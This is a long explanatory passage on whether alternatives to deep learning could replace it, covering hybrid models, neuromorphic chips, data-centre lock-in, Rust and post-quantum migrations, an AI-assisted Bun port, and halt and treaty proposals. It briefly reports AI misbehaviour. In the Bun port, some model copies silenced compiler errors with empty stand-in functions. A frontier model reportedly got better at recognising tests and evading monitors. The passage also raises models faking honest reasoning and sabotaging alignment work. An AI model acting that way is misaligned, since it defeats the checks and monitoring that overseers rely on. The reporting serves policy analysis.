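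A fixed-size summary can't hold every detail of a long text, such as a telephone number that someone asks for 50 pages later. A transformer can look up the number because it keeps a record of every token. Lahoti and colleagues therefore used one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers, and this hybrid beat the plain transformer on both tests of finding facts. They expect developers to use state-space layers mostly in such hybrids.

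NVIDIA, Tencent and the developers of the Kimi models have already built large hybrids that include layers of this general kind. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes one with 9 billion weights that equals or exceeds the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a transformer of similar size, on reasoning tests. It generates text up to six times as fast as Qwen3-8B when reading 8,000 tokens and writing 16,000.

The potential savings are smaller in training. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that training Mamba takes 18% fewer operations than training a transformer with 1 billion weights on texts of 8,000 tokens.

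Chips influenced the design of state-space models at nearly every step, but the transformer survived because these models are worse at finding details. They keep only a fixed-size summary of earlier text, which would limit them on any chip. Hybrids of the two gave companies most of the speed of state-space models without this weakness, and let them keep their GPUs and much of their software. The experiments with Mamba-3 used models far smaller than frontier models. The leading companies don't publish the architectures of their frontier models, so outsiders can't tell how far they have moved away from the transformer.

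### A chip modelled on the brain

Engineers can also build neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by storing data next to the circuits that use it and running those circuits mainly when a signal arrives. This saves much of the energy that a GPU spends moving data to and from memory.

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a small language model to an experimental Intel chip. The model's 370 million weights can take only three values, $-c$, 0 and $c$, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. Abreu and colleagues compared it with transformers on the Jetson Orin Nano, NVIDIA's small computer for robots and other devices, and with two models on an H100. These are the results for texts of 16,000 tokens:

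| Chip and model | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Energy per token read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, adapted model | 41.5 | 405 mJ | 3.7 mJ |
| Jetson, Llama-type transformer | 12.8 | 1,200 mJ | 11.5 mJ |
| H100, transformer | 20.9 | 8,200 mJ | 3.8 mJ |
| H100, same model as on Loihi 2 | 13.5 | 9,800 mJ | 0.9 mJ |

The H100 would perform much better at generating text in a data centre than it did in this test, where it served only one user at a time. Companies normally process many requests together, so the chip can read a weight from memory once and use it for all of them. When reading a long text, which lets it process many tokens at once, the H100 used about a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2 running the same model.

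The Loihi 2 figures are also estimates from a preliminary version. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a larger advantage over small GPUs for a similar model, with up to ten times less energy and four times the speed. Loihi 2 looks promising for robots or phones, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

Abreu and colleagues tested the model on six sets of questions about school science and everyday reasoning, using a GPU to simulate the chip's limited precision. Its accuracy averaged about 40%, compared with 41% for a transformer of the same size and 51% for Qwen2-500M, a somewhat larger, better-trained model. All three are too weak to replace a frontier model.

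Much of the work went into software that GPU users already have. Abreu and colleagues had to program the chip's artificial neurons in microcode, its lowest-level instructions. They wrote their own approximations for two common mathematical functions, partly with tables of stored values. Even summing the squares of a list of numbers needed dedicated neurons, because each neuron holds only its own data. Software also limited the comparison, because they couldn't run their model on the Jetson, which doesn't support the GPU programming language Triton.

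Engineers at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, found that their first neuromorphic chips were very efficient but had few uses. According to IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026), they now combine specialised circuits with more flexible ones. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* considers neuromorphic chips unlikely to replace GPUs in data centres. Even if neuromorphic chips did replace GPUs, they could still run neural networks trained by gradient descent, as Loihi 2 does.

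### What the data centres lock in

The combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had changed little by October, at $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Companies have also committed to future spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, as well as $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The same article reports that Oracle plans to have more than 10 gigawatts of data centres by the end of its 2028 financial year. That is enough power for about 7.5 million American homes. Some of the money is borrowed. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion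 of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Past spending on chips favours deep learning because a company that already owns its chips pays only to run them. Suppose a job costs $1 in electricity and upkeep on existing GPUs. A rival method does it for 40 cents but needs new chips, which add $1 per job. The rival method costs $1.40 in total, so the company keeps its GPUs. If the company had to buy new chips either way, at the same price, the GPUs would cost $2 per job and the rival method would be cheaper.

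This protection weakens as chips age. In early 2025 Amazon cut the write-off period for some of its servers from six years to five, because AI technology was changing so quickly. Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years at about the same time, so companies disagree about how long the equipment stays useful. NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 does about three times as many matrix operations a second as its A100 of 2020, and about 1.8 times as many per unit of electricity, so a company with a fixed power supply has a reason to replace old chips that still work.

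Other parts of a data centre last longer and depend less on the method.

| Part | Rough useful life | Use for another kind of neural network | Use for search on ordinary processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | About five years | High, if it mostly multiplies matrices | Low |
| Network equipment | Several years | High | Moderate, since separate searches exchange less data |
| Power supply and cooling | Decades, for much of it | High | High |
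| Buildings | Decades | High | High |
| Training and serving software | As long as engineers maintain it | Moderate to high | Low |

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to NVIDIA. On that estimate, more than half the money buys equipment that its owner will probably replace within several years. The rest includes power, cooling and buildings, which a successor to deep learning could use. Existing data centres could speed up the successor's adoption, because without them it would have to wait for new grid connections.

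### Why lock-in may be weaker than it looks

Past purchases matter less than they seem to because spending is growing so fast. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent about a quarter of all the capital they have ever invested, by Fitzgerald's figures. A company adding capacity has to buy chips whichever method it chooses, so it compares $2 with $1.40, as in the example above, and can choose the rival method without scrapping anything.

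Frequent replacement of chips helps a rival method only if chips that suit it are for sale. Manufacturers design new chips around what their customers run now, so each generation may suit transformers better than the last. Companies are also unlikely to order chips for a method that hasn't been shown to work, and it may be impossible to show that without the chips. A well-funded start-up could pay for a chip at the prices Hooker gives, though the most advanced designs now cost much more.

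AI-written code could reduce the software barrier sooner. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. A model that can do this for Google's chips might also write the kind of microcode that Abreu and colleagues had to write for Loihi 2. Neural networks can benefit from such help too, but a rival approach has more to gain because engineers have already spent years improving the software for neural networks.

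The models are not yet reliable at this kind of work, and OpenAI's agents still fail most tasks that involve code for serving models. Models also have fewer examples to learn from when a chip is rare. Better code can't remove the basic mismatch between a GPU and a search that branches at every step.

The best chance for a rival to deep learning may be to win a contest on hardware that anyone can buy, as AlexNet did, because companies would then have a reason to pay for chips that suit the new method. Winning this way would be much harder for a method that works well only at the scale of a frontier model.

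## Replacing software in use: memory-safe languages and new encryption

Lock-in can end while the old technology is still in use. Much of the world's basic software is written in the programming languages C and C++, which make dangerous mistakes easy. Most secure internet traffic has relied on encryption that a large quantum computer could break. Companies are now replacing both, mainly for safety.

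### What memory-safe languages prevent

In C, the programmer has to keep track of the memory a program reserves and releases. Suppose a photo viewer releases the memory that held a picture but keeps the address. If the phone then stores a password there, the viewer may read or overwrite it. This is a use-after-free bug. In a buffer overflow, a program writes, say, 300 bytes into a space meant for 256, and the extra bytes overwrite whatever is stored next. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can sometimes take over the device.

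Java avoids such bugs by managing memory while the program runs, but this reduces the speed and control that the lowest layers of an operating system need. Rust does most of the checking before the program runs. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler rejects a program that uses the memory after the owner has released it. Programmers have to check blocks marked "unsafe" themselves, for example where the code calls a C library.

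### How Android lets old code age

Google (2022) explained that it aimed to write more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and leave the existing C and C++ in place. By 2025 its programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
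| 2024 | 36 (projected from data to September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The numbers fell anyway because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Google (2024) models this as exponential decay. If programmers stop adding flaws, the number left after $t$ years is

$$N(t)=N_0\,e^{-t/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the average time a flaw survives, about 2.5 years in Google's simulation. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year and find and fix them at the same rate, so that about 250 are present at any time. If they stop adding flaws, about 34 remain five years later, although nobody has rewritten the old code. Google's programmers still add some C++, so the real decline is slower than this.

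The decay depends on how people look for flaws. If they mostly examine recent changes, some flaws in old code may remain only because nobody has looked for them. AI agents that search old code cheaply could then raise the number of known flaws for a while, though finding them would also help programmers fix them.

In *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), Google estimates about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's C and C++, compared with 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure comes from a single vulnerability in about 5 million lines, which Google fixed before release. An estimate based on one case is uncertain, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is still only about 1.1 per million lines. Attackers and researchers have had much longer to search the C and C++ code, so the true difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, but it would have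 to be hundreds of times smaller for Rust to have no advantage.

Rust also saved work. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that Google undoes medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. These are Google's own figures, but they help explain why the company kept adopting Rust without being legally required to. Buyers of safer AI, by contrast, usually expect to pay more or get less.

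Governments have mostly relied on advice. The American National Security Agency (NSA) recommended memory-safe languages in 2022, shortly before Google published its first results, according to Malwarebytes' *Android is slowly mastering memory management vulnerabilities* (2022). In "Product Security Bad Practices" (2024), the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, asked makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish a plan by 1 January 2026 for removing memory-safety flaws from existing products, starting with the riskiest parts, such as network-facing code. The request is not binding and sets no deadline for replacing C.

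### Why encryption has to change before the threat arrives

Two computers that have never communicated before can use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key over an open line. RSA, one of the oldest methods, is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor them quickly. Nobody is known to have built one that large, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and read it once such a machine exists, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later".

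The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $y$ the years it takes to change the encryption, and $z$ the years until a quantum computer can break the old method. Some data will be exposed if

$$x+y>z .$$

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 15 years, needs 6 years to change its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years. The last records sent under the old encryption must stay secret until year 21, but an attacker can read them from year 12. Changing the encryption in year 12 would not protect copies the attacker already has.

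A new encryption method can also fail. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke SIKE, a method the US standards institute NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. Many systems therefore use a hybrid of an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

### Deadlines and progress

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and proposed a timetable for withdrawing the old methods that November, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). According to Encryption Consulting, "deprecated" methods are still allowed but discouraged, while "disallowed" ones no longer meet NIST's standards. The table also includes the NSA's deadlines, from Axelspire's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, and a 2026 executive order described in Cloudflare's *Post-quantum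 encryption adoption from AS14466*.

| Date | Set by | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | NSA | New purchases for national security systems use approved methods |
| 2029 | Cloudflare, for itself | All its services are secure against quantum computers |
| 2030 | US executive order | Migration deadline |
| After 2030 | NIST's draft | Common versions of the old methods, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, are deprecated |
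| 2033 | NSA | Owners have updated or replaced older equipment |
| After 2035 | NIST's draft | The old methods are disallowed |

NIST's timetable is guidance and was still a draft in mid-2026. It gives some stronger versions of the old methods no deprecation period. A reader in the discussion of *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, 2024) found it odd that a method could go straight from acceptable to disallowed. A period of official discouragement would give organisations a reason to start replacing these methods before the final year.

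Encryption has changed quickly. Cloudflare switched on the new key agreement by default in October 2022, and it protected 52% of the traffic in the company's report for 2025, according to heise's *Cloudflare Report*. heise's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029* puts the share of human traffic at over 65% by April 2026. Most of the growth came through ordinary browser updates, so users didn't have to do anything. The figure covers only traffic to Cloudflare. The company's connections to its customers' own servers also need the change.

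Authentication, which proves that a website is genuine, is further behind. It is less urgent because an attacker with a future quantum computer can't impersonate a bank in a past conversation. It is also harder to change, because one of the new digital signatures takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, and many organisations have to replace certificates and long-lived keys. Cloudflare plans to make the change in stages from mid-2026 to 2029.

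Organisations also have to switch the old methods off. Otherwise, an attacker can make two computers that both support the new method fall back to the old one, which is called a downgrade attack (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Android gets safer with each new piece of Rust, even if the old code stays for decades, but with authentication much of the benefit comes only when the old method is gone. That is a good reason to set a firm deadline.

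### Porting Bun in 11 days

Google leaves old code in place partly because rewriting it has always been slow and expensive. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and has 22 million downloads a month. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and its users kept running into crashes and memory leaks. Sumner supervised the conversion to Rust by himself and finished it in 11 days, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an early version of its Claude Fable 5.

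He first spent three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The resulting code had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's tests until the new version passed all of them on six platforms. The tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on either version.

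The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, during which they could not have improved Bun in other ways. The models also needed close supervision. Some copies undid one another's work, and some removed compiler errors by replacing the affected function with an empty stand-in.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which Sumner says his team has fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, the line checked a result and added a file to a list. Rust removes that kind of check before release, so the finished program no longer added the file.

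Outsiders had mixed findings. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, describes a test that repeatedly reads the same file into memory. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds, while the new version's peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. Prisma also found that the new version recovered lost database connections after a pause, which the old one had failed to do. It chose the new version, written in Rust, for its own service but says that people still need to audit the unsafe code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Anthropic's coding agent in July and found the new Bun inside, weeks before Bun's first stable release of that version in August.

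Other checks found problems with the port's memory safety. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes a bug report in May which showed that ordinary Rust code in the port could still use memory after the program had released it. The compiler could not detect the danger because the code called a function with an unsafe block inside. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that programmers could remove about 9,300. Most of the port's lines are outside such blocks, but a mistake inside one can make the code that relies on it unsafe, and the audit also found functions that looked safe but were not.

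Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust tests that had let so many bugs through in the Zig version. The question is fair, though he has an interest in the matter. Rust's compiler partly answers it by catching many of the memory mistakes that the tests missed, but the regressions show that neither the tests nor the compiler caught every change in behaviour. Kelley also argues that Bun could have made some of its improvements in speed and size without leaving Zig, so they are weak evidence for changing languages.

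A commenter in a forum thread about his essay objects that the $165,000 leaves out the cost of turning a literal translation into good Rust. That cost could be considerable, but the port still shows that a company can now switch programming languages for much less than before. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks others can repeat the port if they have very thorough tests, an engineer who knows the program well and enough money for the model.

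### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

Rust's first stable version came out in 2015, four years before Google made memory-safe languages a priority for Android. NIST also had standards for new encryption methods before it proposed dates for withdrawing the old ones. If a government set a deadline today for withdrawing neural networks, it could not name a replacement that does the same work.

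The replacements also did the same job as the originals. A Rust function can take the same inputs and return the same results as a C++ function, and the new encryption still gives two computers a shared key. Sumner could therefore use the old Bun's behaviour as the standard for the new one. But someone who replaces a neural network for safety wants the replacement to behave differently in the dangerous cases, and nobody can list all of those in advance. Requiring identical answers would preserve the network's faults along with its abilities.

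Android's programmers could replace one component at a time because Rust and C++ code can call each other. An engineer can't replace only the part of a language model that gives medical advice, because the same weights contribute to many abilities. We also shouldn't expect a neural network to become safer with age the way old code does, because removing one fault can create others.

Neural networks are in one respect easier to withdraw than old C code, because companies often replace frontier models within a year or two, while some C code has run for decades. If a suitable alternative existed, companies could adopt it at the next change of model without converting the old one. They can already apply Google's rule to new products by using ordinary code wherever it does the job and a neural network only where it doesn't. AI makes that code cheaper to write and, for some tasks, to prove correct.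 Following the rule would reduce how much people depend on neural networks, but tasks that nobody knows how to program would still need them.

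## Which comes first: halting, deploying or replacing

No other kind of AI can yet do what neural networks do, so people who want to replace them have to say what developers should do in the meantime. Developers could hold back powerful networks until an alternative is ready, deploy them and replace them later, use them to build the alternative, or halt their development first. How well each option works depends heavily on how fast the alternative improves compared with frontier networks.

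### How long catching up would take

Suppose somebody had an alternative as capable as GPT-4. This is only an illustration, because no system without a neural network has a place on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on that index and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the alternative would be about 41 points behind. If it gains $a$ points a year and the frontier gains $f$, it catches up after

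$$t=\frac{41.2}{a-f}$$

years, as long as $a$ is larger than $f$.

| Alternative's yearly gain | Frontier's yearly gain | Years to catch up | Frontier's score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 8.2 | 291 |
| 30 | 15 | 2.7 | 208 |
| 15 | 15 | Never | – |
| 15 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 208 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.7 | 167 |

The alternative needs 2.7 years to catch up if it gains 30 points a year while the frontier gains 15, or if it gains 15 while the frontier is halted. Without a halt, however, the networks gain another 41 points in that time, as much as they gained between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. On the November version of the scale, GPT-4 scores 122 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, and this wider gap makes every wait about a quarter longer.

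These assumptions favor the alternative. Nobody has written a readable program that produces text even as well as GPT-2, and new methods don't always improve steadily. An alternative that stopped improving ten points below deep learning would never catch up, even during a halt.

### Waiting for the alternative

Under Dalrymple's original plan for Safeguarded AI, rival developers would agree to wait for AI with guarantees. This plan came closest to having the alternative ready first. Each developer would have to believe that the alternative was worth waiting for and that the others were waiting too. ARIA now considers a timely agreement less likely. It is too late to wait before deploying chatbots and coding agents, because companies have already deployed them. Developers could still wait before putting neural networks in charge of power grids or building systems far more capable than today's.

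In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes to "close the Gates" to superintelligence and to general AI that people can't control, and to build what he calls "Tool AI" instead. He argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. If he is right, an alternative to deep learning doesn't have to catch up with the frontier. But a neural network can also be a tool, so his proposal mainly limits how general and independent AI becomes, not how engineers build it.

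Waiting for an alternative fails if one developer loses patience. It could also end badly if the alternative arrives on time but learns more efficiently and has no safe goals, as Byrnes fears.

### Deploying now and replacing later

Google replaced its old translation system while people were using it, and AMI Labs would likewise compete with language models that are already in use. Nobody has to stop work, and customers can compare the new method with the old one. But this order is safe only if the networks do nothing irreversible while in service and people can still remove them afterwards.

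Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is confident that networks can be safe enough. In an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. The objection is serious because Anthropic would have to rely on tests and monitoring, and OpenAI's newest model has become better at recognising tests and evading monitors.

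Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, think the warning would come too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They can't test this in advance, but if they are right, a replacement developed after such a failure would be useless.

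Removing the networks could be difficult even without a disaster. If a safer successor scored 20 points lower on Epoch's index, switching to it would set a company back about 16 months at the current pace of progress. Few companies would switch voluntarily, so a government would probably have to set a deadline, as with encryption, before anyone knew when the danger would arrive.

### Using networks to build their successor

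ARIA's proof tools depend on frontier models, and constructability depends on language models to write the code that replaces them. Both approaches need a period when models are good enough to do this work but not good enough to sabotage it unnoticed. Scher and colleagues, writing about plans to automate alignment research, doubt that developers can count on such a period. They argue that early general AI may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger systems are more dangerous to build. Their argument is weaker where a proof checker can catch mistakes and stronger where a model helps to write the specification.

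AI also speeds up work on the frontier. In the illustration, an alternative that gains 20 points a year catches up after 8.2 years, at about 291 points. If help from AI doubles both rates, it catches up after 4.1 years, but still at about 291 points. If the danger depends on how capable the networks are rather than on the date, equal help doesn't help the alternative arrive in time. It needs more help than the frontier gets.

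Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable, though it allows safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants a law that would start with a similar wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such waits could give people building an alternative to deep learning first use of each new model, if their work counted as safety research. Regulators would decide this under a law, but Anthropic decides it itself under its present rule, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out.

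### Proposals to halt first

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and his co-authors, describes three phases. In Phase 0, governments would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. In Phase 1, they would build international institutions that could withstand secret projects and rivalry between states. Phase 2 is for developing a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and for learning to engineer AI that is safe by design.

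If frontier development were halted for twenty years, the alternative in the illustration would have to gain only about two points a year to reach GPT-6 Astra's level. But the ban on AI that improves AI could prevent researchers from using language models to build the alternative, at least if regulators applied it broadly.

Scher and colleagues have drafted the text of a treaty. The United States and China would lead it and each could veto decisions. The main limits apply to the number of operations in a training run:

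| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ operations | No approval needed |
| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above $10^{24}$ | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty, above $10^{23}$ | Banned |

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the upper limit allows. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than legislation. The upper limit here is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, which triggers extra duties but no ban.

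The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a declared facility. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit of $10^{24}$ operations, so a small secret cluster would be of little use. A cluster of 1,000 would reach it in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find data centres with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000, so the treaty would also rely on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

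Limits on computation also weaken as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ operations could in three years achieve what takes $2.7\times10^{25}$ today, more than GPT-4 needed. They would therefore ban or monitor research that makes general AI more capable or more efficient to train. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. That makes enforcement more practical, but governments would still have to monitor a whole profession.

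The halt could last decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also want strong controls on misuse. None of these suggested conditions requires replacing deep learning, so the halt could end with safer neural networks.

### What the treaty would leave for alternatives

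Under the MIRI draft, people could keep using existing models on monitored chips, so researchers could still have them write code and proofs. Research on specific applications, such as medicine or task-specific robots, would also continue. ARIA could continue developing verified software, and a company could build a verified controller for a power grid.

Scientist AI would be harder to develop under the treaty. LawZero wants to train its network from scratch, and a version on GPT-4's scale would be far above the limit. The treaty's technical body could make an exception for training it considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto the exception. For a training run between the two thresholds, LawZero would need its training method to be on the approved list.

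The draft treaty's definition of a training run refers to adjusting the parameters of a neural network, so it seems not to cover a search for programs that have no weights. Scher and colleagues close this gap through the treaty's limits on research, which also cover other kinds of AI if they would bring superintelligence materially closer. They argue that other methods would probably need much less computation, so the treaty could not survive if those methods succeeded. For example, 16 unmonitored H100s could complete Byrnes's estimated training run for brain-like AI in about two weeks.

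This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the last row of the catch-up table, where the frontier stands still while the alternative keeps improving, would not apply. Under this treaty, an alternative could improve at narrow tasks, but governments would restrict it once it began to approach general AI. *A Narrow Path* provides for such work more clearly, in Phase 2, but only after the international system is stable. A halt meant to produce a replacement would need an exemption for general alternatives that regulators could judge safe before anyone built them, and nobody can yet make that judgment reliably.

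*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June 2026, argues for a ban because no technical solution for keeping people in control is in sight. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban would allow other kinds of AI to replace today's networks, but not to become far more capable than them.

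### Why a partial halt favours whoever keeps going

According to Amodei, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops for a year while a rival keeps gaining 15 points a year. The rival catches up after six months and ends the year 7.5 points ahead, probably having won some of the first company's customers. The companies most willing to stop are likely to be the ones most worried about safety, so companies that worry less would take the lead.

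Countries that pause could also lose their lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. An alternative to deep learning would gain little from either pause, because it would have to compete with the best system anyone has built.

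Amodei replies that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as restricting chip exports. thezvi thinks the lead is even larger, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. He has a point, since a follower can copy methods that others have tested, but a leader has to find new ones. The example above may therefore exaggerate how far the rival gets ahead, though the rival could still catch up.

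Supporters of a treaty want everyone to stop at the same time. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so an agreement between the two would cover about 90% of that capacity. For countries that refuse to join, Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions, and if those fail, action to disrupt their projects. Such action could start a conflict, but they accept that risk because they think an unchecked race could kill everyone.

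In November 2024 the two countries agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that promise didn't require either of them to give up a profitable industry or admit inspectors. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says that a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. One reason, according to Anthropic in June, is that training an AI is far easier to hide than a missile silo (Channels TV, *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, 2026). Despite the headline, the company asked only for the option of a pause that all the main developers would join and could verify.

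### The pauses of 2026

The companies paused some of their work in 2026, but separately. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says in *People must remain in control of the future* came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, while smaller research projects continued.

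Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company decides when its safety work is good enough. In its October share prospectus, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, and it released new models before and after that. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

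Pauses this short give an alternative almost no time to catch up. If every frontier developer stopped for six weeks, an alternative gaining 15 points a year would close 1.7 points of its 41-point gap, so it would need about 24 such pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic also used their pauses to make their own networks safer, not to look for a successor.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading American AI companies asked the American government to support international tools for a coordinated slowdown, so that governments and companies could gain time if they needed it. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) describes their statement, known as the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and they wanted to avoid one country or company stopping alone.

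In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In June, he had signed an order that gives the government 30 days to review the most powerful American models before their release. A review can delay one model, but the company can keep training the next. The MIRI treaty can't start without the United States.

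Delay has also made such a treaty harder to design. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft concentrated on training because they thought running existing models would not contribute much to creating superintelligence. METR's researchers now believe that help from AI explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A halt that began now might also have to limit how companies use their existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would need more invasive controls.

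Conditional limits have more support among the companies than a halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law to block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI proposes shared thresholds too, partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

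OpenAI wants developers to show that they can monitor their models before they pass the first threshold. If frontier networks repeatedly failed that test, the requirement would work like a halt on opaque systems only. A readable alternative could pass and keep improving, which would give investors a commercial reason to fund one. But companies would also have a reason to argue for an easy test, and a network might pass by writing out reasoning that only looks honest.

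OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). It equals $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token, so a model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Pachocki admits that laboratories calculate it differently. It also works only for systems that assign probabilities to text, so it could not be applied to AXIOM or AMI's world models. OpenAI says the standards must suit different technical approaches and would also use other evaluations. Regulators would need those evaluations to detect a successor that became dangerous without predicting text.
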